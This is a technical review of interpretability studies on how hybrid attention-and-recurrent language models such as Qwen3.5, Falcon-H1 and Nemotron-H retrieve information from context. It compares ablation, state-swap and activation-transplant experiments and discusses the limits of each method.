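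The 0% result is good evidence that these models need attention to retrieve, but weak evidence that the recurrent layers contribute nothing, because if a lookup needs both kinds of layer, removing either one brings accuracy to zero. Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) got almost the same result by removing recurrence in *Who Asks, Who Answers*. When they removed the token mixer of the earliest recurrent layer in Qwen3.5 and Granite-4.0-H models and left all attention layers intact, accuracy on a simple lookup fell to 5% or less. Michalak and Abreu's reasoning would then imply that retrieval in these models depends exclusively on recurrence.

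Lee, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Mamba-Transformer Hybrids for Memory Recall and Language Modeling*, found a similar pattern in hybrids they trained from scratch. Removing the first block, which contains both kinds of layer, lowered performance on recall tasks by up to 90%.

Michalak and Abreu also switched off attention in RecurrentGemma-2B while it read the prompt and switched it back on while it wrote the answer. Accuracy was 68.8%, higher than the unmodified model's 50.3%, so this model needs attention mainly when it writes the answer. In that run, only the recurrent layers could move information between positions during reading, so the keys and values that attention later used came from vectors it had not helped to build. The recurrent layers may have added little to those vectors, since the words of the sentence are already present in the embeddings.

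### Split-prefill and state-swap

Researchers can also leave every layer running and erase only what one memory has stored. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) does this with a split-prefill method, which divides each prompt into a context and a question. The model first processes the context normally, filling the KV cache and the recurrent states. The researchers then erase one of these two memories, and the model processes the question and answers with the other. They count the short convolution's stored inputs as part of the recurrent memory.

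Two of the tasks require exact retrieval. The model must either look up a value in a dictionary of 15 to 30 entries or return the item at a given position in a list. The other two concern how the model answers. The context contains either an instruction to answer in a certain language or a description of a persona, such as a pirate.

| Task | Qwen3.5-4B, both memories | KV cache only | Recurrent state only | Falcon-H1-3B, both memories | KV cache only | Recurrent state only |
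|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| List position | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.00 |
| Language | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| Persona | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.06 | 0.28 |

The retrieval result held in nearly all of the nine hybrids tested. With only the recurrent state, every model scored zero on both retrieval tasks, except Falcon-H1-34B, which scored 2% on lists. The results for language and persona were less uniform. In Falcon-H1-34B, language scored higher with the recurrent state (0.41, against 0.25 with the KV cache), while persona scored higher with the KV cache (0.33, against 0.18 with the recurrent state).

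The state-swap method gives the model a KV cache from one context and a recurrent state from another. Each context contains a different dictionary and an instruction about which language to use. If the KV cache comes from a context that asks for French and the recurrent state from one that asks for German, the model gives the value from the first dictionary in a German sentence. The value and the language followed the expected memory at least 99% of the time in Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B, but in only 71% to 72% of trials in Falcon-H1-34B.

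The KV cache can contain an instruction that the model doesn't follow. In 90% of trials with only the KV cache, Qwen3.5-9B could name the language the context had asked for, but it almost always gave the name in English. With only the recurrent state, it gave the name in the requested language in 95% of trials, answering "Français", for example, instead of "French".

The recurrent state keeps some record of individual words. Afendulev and colleagues gave models a list such as "bed, rest, pillow, dream" and asked whether a certain word was in it. Using only its recurrent state, Qwen3.5-4B answered yes for 98% of words in the list and 10% of unrelated absent words, but also for 87% of absent words closely associated with the list, such as "sleep". It could therefore recognise what a list was about, and often whether a word fitted it, without being able to return a particular item.

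Afendulev and colleagues acknowledge that erasing one memory creates a combination the model never meets in ordinary use, and that this mismatch could cause part of the failure. State-swap is less prone to this problem because both memories come from real contexts. They also warn that a software error could produce a false zero. Many implementations silently ignore a restored recurrent state when the question arrives as a block of several tokens, so the model behaves as if it had never read the context. They therefore checked for each model that restoring the state changed the output.

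Neither method isolates the attention layers' own work. All layers process the question normally, so recurrent layers can still help determine what to look up. Earlier recurrent layers also contribute to the residual vectors from which the cached keys and values are computed. The experiments therefore show which memory carries a piece of information from the context to the question, but not which layers prepare or use it.

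Lee, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Memory Pathways*, applied a similar restriction to more realistic questions about documents and stories. Qwen3.5-4B answered 30.2% correctly when both attention and the recurrent state could reach the document, 20.2% when only attention could, and 5.1% when only the recurrent state could. Attention matters more, but blocking the recurrent state still lowered accuracy by a third. The loss was proportionally larger when the answer did not appear word for word in the document. With attention alone, the model kept 46% of its accuracy on those questions and 63% on the others.

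Training can change this balance. Ordinary fine-tuning on question answering raised the attention-only score to 25.0% but left the recurrent-only score at 5.0%. Lee and colleagues then added a second training objective that made the model answer while attention could not reach the document. This improved the use of the recurrent route and raised average accuracy with both memories by 3.9 percentage points in Qwen3.5-4B and 5.2 in Nemotron-H-4B. The low recurrent-only scores therefore depend partly on training and partly on the limits of a fixed-size state.

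### Function vectors

A model can also use its context to learn a task. After a few examples such as "France: Paris" and "Japan: Tokyo", it will complete "Italy:" with "Rome". Earlier work on transformers found attention heads whose output at the last token represents the task. Averaging a head's output over many prompts for the same task gives a function vector. Adding this vector to the model's activations on a prompt without examples can make the model perform the task.

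In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025) looked for these heads in models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. To score each head, they shuffled the examples in a prompt so that questions and answers no longer matched, replaced the head's output with its average from correct prompts, and measured how much the right answer's logit rose. They then added the average outputs of the top-scoring heads to prompts without examples. In a separate test, they replaced those heads' outputs with a general average.

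Adding function vectors clearly improved the performance of transformers, Mamba-1 and two hybrids on tasks that draw on stored knowledge, such as naming capitals. In the hybrids, most of the benefit came from the attention heads. On tasks that require understanding a passage, such as detecting hate speech, the effects were smaller and less consistent, and adding vectors to the hybrids' recurrent heads lowered performance.

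The evidence for attention's role is stronger in Zamba2 than in Hymba. Hymba has 25 attention heads and one Mamba head in each of its 32 layers, because Wang and colleagues count all channels of a Mamba-1 layer as a single head. Attention therefore accounts for 800 of the 832 heads, so a random selection would also consist mostly of attention heads. Zamba2 has 192 attention heads and 2,368 Mamba-2 heads, so the head counts can't explain a concentration in attention there.

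The pure Mamba-2 model hardly responded when Wang and colleagues added function vectors, but averaging out its top-scoring heads hurt about as much as in other models. The heads therefore matter, even though their average output is not enough to produce the behaviour. Wang and colleagues suggest that each Mamba-2 head may be too small to represent a whole task. Alternatively, several heads may represent the task jointly, or their contribution may depend on the specific prompt, so that averaging destroys it.

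### The Encode–Address circuit

Zeng and colleagues used transplants to test what recurrent layers contribute when attention does the lookup. Their prompts contain a dictionary of eight pairs, such as cherry=steel and mango=wood, followed by a question about one key. The model's reply already begins "The value of mango is", so the next token should be "wood".

They first located the lookup in the 32-layer Qwen3.5-9B by cutting off all layers after a chosen point and reading the prediction from there. Accuracy stayed at chance until they included attention layer 19, which raised it about two thirds of the way from chance to the full model's accuracy. They call such an attention layer a reader.

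Next, they removed the recurrent layers in blocks of three, setting the token mixers' outputs to zero but keeping the MLPs. Two blocks stood out. Removing the earliest, which they call the Encode block, reduced accuracy to 0.01. Removing the Address block, layers 16 to 18, just before the reader, cut the reader's attention to the right entry from 0.83 to 0.06 and the correct answer's lead over an alternative from 23.8 logits to 11.6. Accuracy still stayed at 1.00 because two later attention layers compensated for the reader's failure.

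For the transplant, Zeng and colleagues used pairs of prompts with the same dictionary but different questions, for example about "banana" in the donor prompt and "ginger" in the host prompt. They copied the Address block's output at the final token from the donor run into the host run. The model then answered with the value of the donor prompt's word in 97% to 99% of cases, depending on the wording of the prompt. No other block's output had this effect.

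Further experiments traced how the block does this:

- They recomputed the reader's attention with parts from a run without the Address block. Using the query from that run, the reader picked the right entry in only about half of the prompts. Using the keys from that run, it always picked the right entry. The block therefore shapes the query rather than the dictionary's keys.
- They copied the donor's recurrent states in layers 16 to 18 just before the final token, and let the host process that token itself. The answer changed in 99% of cases. Replacing the block's input at the final token had no effect, so the information about which key to look up was already in the recurrent state.

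In these prompts, recurrent layers therefore build the query, and attention uses it to look up the value. But the reply repeats the key only a few tokens before the end, so the Address block has to carry just one word over that short distance. The experiment doesn't show whether the block could do the same if the key appeared much earlier.

The Encode block, the earliest recurrent block, is essential to retrieval in this model, but its recurrence isn't needed. When Zeng and colleagues replaced the block with a single linear map that processes each token separately, retrieval accuracy returned to 1.00. This means the later layers only need each token's vector in a form they can use for the lookup. The replacement also raised perplexity on ordinary text from 10.6 to 44.7, so the block does more than this for general language.

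### Moving the Address block between models

Zeng and colleagues also tested whether the Address block of one model works in another. Qwen3.5 and Granite-4.0-H represent information differently, so the researchers first fitted linear maps between the two models' activations. They then replaced Granite's Address block with Qwen's, without changing the weights of either model.

| Block taken from | Inserted into | Accuracy with the inserted block | With no replacement | With only a linear map |
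|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Granite-4.0-1B | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| Granite-4.0-1B | Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Granite-4.0-7B | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| Granite-4.0-7B | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

The last row comes from a version of Qwen3.5-9B cut off after layer 19, which scores 0.75 with its own block. In the other three rows, a Gated DeltaNet block can substitute for a Mamba-2 block or the reverse. When the inserted block's token mixers were switched off, the score was at most 0.28, so the recurrence itself is necessary.

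This is good evidence that the two architectures solve this step in compatible ways. It may be weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it seems, because many recurrent blocks might be able to carry a word across a few tokens. Inserting a different recurrent block from the donor model would test this, but Zeng and colleagues report no such control.

The block's importance varies with model size. The figures below appear to be averages over three prompt wordings, which would explain why the 9B model scores 0.92 below and 1.00 above.

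| Model | Number of Address blocks | Accuracy without them | Share of answers redirected by transplanting them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 1 | 0.06 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 1 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1 | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 5 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 3 | 0.34 | 0.75 |

In the 4B and 9B models, recurrent blocks after the Address block carry a weaker signal about the key, which is enough for later readers when the main signal is missing. In the two largest models, no single block can redirect the answer. The 35B model is a mixture of experts that uses only about 3 billion parameters per token, but Zeng and colleagues don't establish whether this explains its greater dependence on the Address blocks.

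### The key handoff

The questions in Zeng and colleagues' prompts name the key, but other questions require the model to work it out first. For example, given "the ball belongs to Alice" and "Alice is in the garden", a model asked where the ball is must first find "Alice" and then use that as the key to find "the garden".

Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026), in *The Key Handoff*, studied when Alice becomes available as a key and when a model converts that key into an answer. They copied the residual vector at the final token of one story, the donor, into another, the recipient, and let the model finish the recipient story. The copied vector could contain the computed key, the finished answer or a pointer to the position of the relevant fact, so they arranged the stories to make each possibility predict a different place.

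In the donor, Alice has the ball, and the fact in row 14 is that she is in the office. The recipient contains different facts, and its question is where the pen is. The correct answer is the bedroom. If the model names another place after the transplant, that place indicates what the vector contained.

| If the transplanted vector contains | The recipient should favour | Because in the recipient |
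|---|---|---|
| The finished answer | Office | The model copies the donor's answer |
| The key, Alice | Garden | Alice is in the garden |
| A pointer to row 14 | Kitchen | Row 14 places Bob in the kitchen |
| None of these | No particular place | Carol's place, the hall, serves as a baseline |

The key effect is the change in the garden's logit minus the change in the hall's. If the transplant raises the logits for garden by 3, kitchen by 1 and hall by 0.5, the key effect is 2.5 and the position effect is 0.5. Subtracting the hall's change removes any change that affects all places equally. Kale and colleagues also rotated the places among these roles, so a model's preference for one word could not produce the result.

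They repeated the transplant at every layer of twelve models, including transformers and hybrids. Their depth profiles mostly used versions of the task with arbitrary keys and numbers instead of people and rooms. In every profile, the key effect was largest just before the layer that contributed most to the answer. Across that layer, the key effect fell and the effect for the donor's finished answer rose. In Nemotron-H, that layer was layer 40, the last attention layer. The model's attention layers accounted for 95% of the rise in the answer effect, although they make up four of its 28 token mixers.

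The vector also contained some information about position. When the key and the row pointed to different places, the key's place ranked first among seven candidates in 39% of Nemotron-H's stories, against 14% by chance. The key had a larger effect than position, but a transplant did not always determine the answer.

To see what carries the key to this attention layer, Kale and colleagues compared two runs that differed only in the key, Alice or Bob. They replaced the outputs of selected recurrent layers in the Alice run with those from the Bob run. In all four hybrids they tested, this weakened the lookup for Alice and created part of a lookup for Bob. Replacing the outputs of other recurrent layers left Alice's lookup almost intact but also created some of Bob's. The selected layers are therefore necessary for finding Alice, but the evidence about Bob is less specific to them.

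A few attention heads then do the lookup. Eight heads in layer 40 of Nemotron-H reproduced nearly the whole key effect, and the eight best heads in Granite-H reproduced 69% to 75% of it. The heads used the recipient's facts to find the garden rather than passing on an answer the donor had already computed. Kale and colleagues call this a handoff, because recurrent layers carry the key and attention converts it into an answer.

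This agrees with Zeng and colleagues' account, although the tasks and methods differ. It also gives attention an earlier role. In the five hybrids where attention and recurrent layers alternate, a probe's ability to identify the key improved most across an attention layer. Attention may therefore find Alice first, and recurrent layers may then carry that information to the next attention layer.

### Retrieval after the last attention layer

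Kale and colleagues studied hybrids in which two to eight recurrent layers follow the last attention layer. These layers can retrieve information from the context only through their own states. To test whether they do, the researchers changed only the facts in those states.

The test story places Alice in the garden and asks where her ball is. At the final token, the states of the last recurrent layers were replaced with states from one of two other prompts, both of which ask about Carol's cup, which is in the hall. In the first prompt, Alice is in the garden and Bob is in the kitchen. In the second, they are swapped. If the last layers look up Alice's location in their states, the states from the second prompt should shift the model's answer toward the kitchen more than those from the first.

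It did so in four of seven hybrids, multiplying the odds of kitchen against garden by an average of 1.3 to 2.7. The effect was largest in Nemotron-H, where it appeared in all 200 stories. Swapping two places that the question didn't depend on multiplied the odds by only 1.06 in that model. In a further test, where the key and its row pointed to different places, the lookup mainly followed the key.

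The effect is usually too small to change the answer because attention has already made the right place much more likely. If a model gives garden a probability of 90% and kitchen 1%, a factor of 2.7 raises kitchen only to about 2.7%. When Kale and colleagues skipped the last attention layer's update at the final token, the share of stories in which the top answer was the place in the recurrent memory rose by 22 percentage points in Nemotron-H and by 1.4 to 11 points in the other three models.

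Three hybrids showed no such lookup. One of them, RecurrentGemma-9B, has no obvious way to perform it because its state contains no table of keys and values. The other two, Nemotron-H-47B and Nano-12B-v2, use Mamba-2, so having Mamba-2 layers is not enough. Nano-9B-v2, which Nvidia made by shrinking Nano-12B-v2, did show the lookup. In Nemotron-H, the effect disappeared when the story used numbers instead of places. The ability therefore depends on both the individual model and the task.

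### Whether retrieval depends exclusively on attention

Michalak and Abreu's word "exclusively" covers several claims, and the evidence for them differs. Attention is necessary for reliable exact retrieval in the hybrids tested so far, because removing it or preventing it from reaching the context reduces accuracy to zero or nearly zero. Both transplant studies also indicate that attention performs most of the lookup.

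Recurrent layers also contribute to retrieval. They supply the query in Zeng and colleagues' models and carry the key in Kale and colleagues' models. In four hybrids, they also retrieve some facts on their own. Michalak and Abreu's experiment could not have detected most of this. It measured whether the model reproduced a sentence, so a shift in the odds too small to change the output would have registered as no effect. It also removed the attention layers that would have used a query from the recurrent layers.

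Their models also differ from those in the transplant studies. Two of their three models are from the RecurrentGemma family, the only one in which Kale and colleagues would not expect a lookup in the recurrent state. The narrower claim that the last recurrent layers don't retrieve may well be true of RecurrentGemma.

### What removal and transplant can show

Qwen3.5-9B answers correctly without its Address block, but a transplanted Address output determines its answer. These findings are compatible because removal tests whether the model can do without a component, and a transplant tests whether the component's activation is enough to change the result with the rest of the model still working.

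Redundancy can make either method miss a component. Suppose two attention layers each add 10 logits to the value that their query selects. If a researcher disables the first query, the right answer leads by 10 logits instead of 20, so accuracy doesn't change. If the researcher instead replaces the first query with one from another prompt, the original value and the value selected by the new query each receive 10 logits, and the transplant may appear to fail.

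Granite-4.0-7B behaves much like this example. Transplanting its first Address block moved the first reader's attention to the donor's entry but changed the answer in only 3% to 6% of cases. Transplanting both Address blocks changed the answer in 90% to 100%. Zeng and colleagues noticed the first block's effect because they measured attention as well as the answer. The size of the transplanted unit matters for the same reason. In both Qwen models where they tried transplanting single layers of the Address block, no single layer affected the answer, although transplanting the whole block almost always did.

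Unnatural activations cause the opposite error, making a component seem more important than it is. The clearest case is the Encode block, where setting the output to zero destroyed retrieval, but a linear map with no memory of other tokens restored it. Retrieval had failed because later layers received vectors in a form they weren't trained on. Some of the damage from switching off all attention may have the same cause, and Michalak and Abreu acknowledge that each change to the residual stream disturbs everything computed after it.

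Transplants reduce this problem because the inserted activation comes from a real run of the same model. They do not eliminate it, because the activation is inserted into a context that did not produce it. A later layer could respond to the mismatch, or to information in the activation that it would normally ignore. Kale and colleagues' test of the last recurrent layers partly controls for this. They inserted two sets of states that were equally foreign to the test story and differed only in where Alice and Bob were, so subtracting one result from the other cancels the disturbances common to both.
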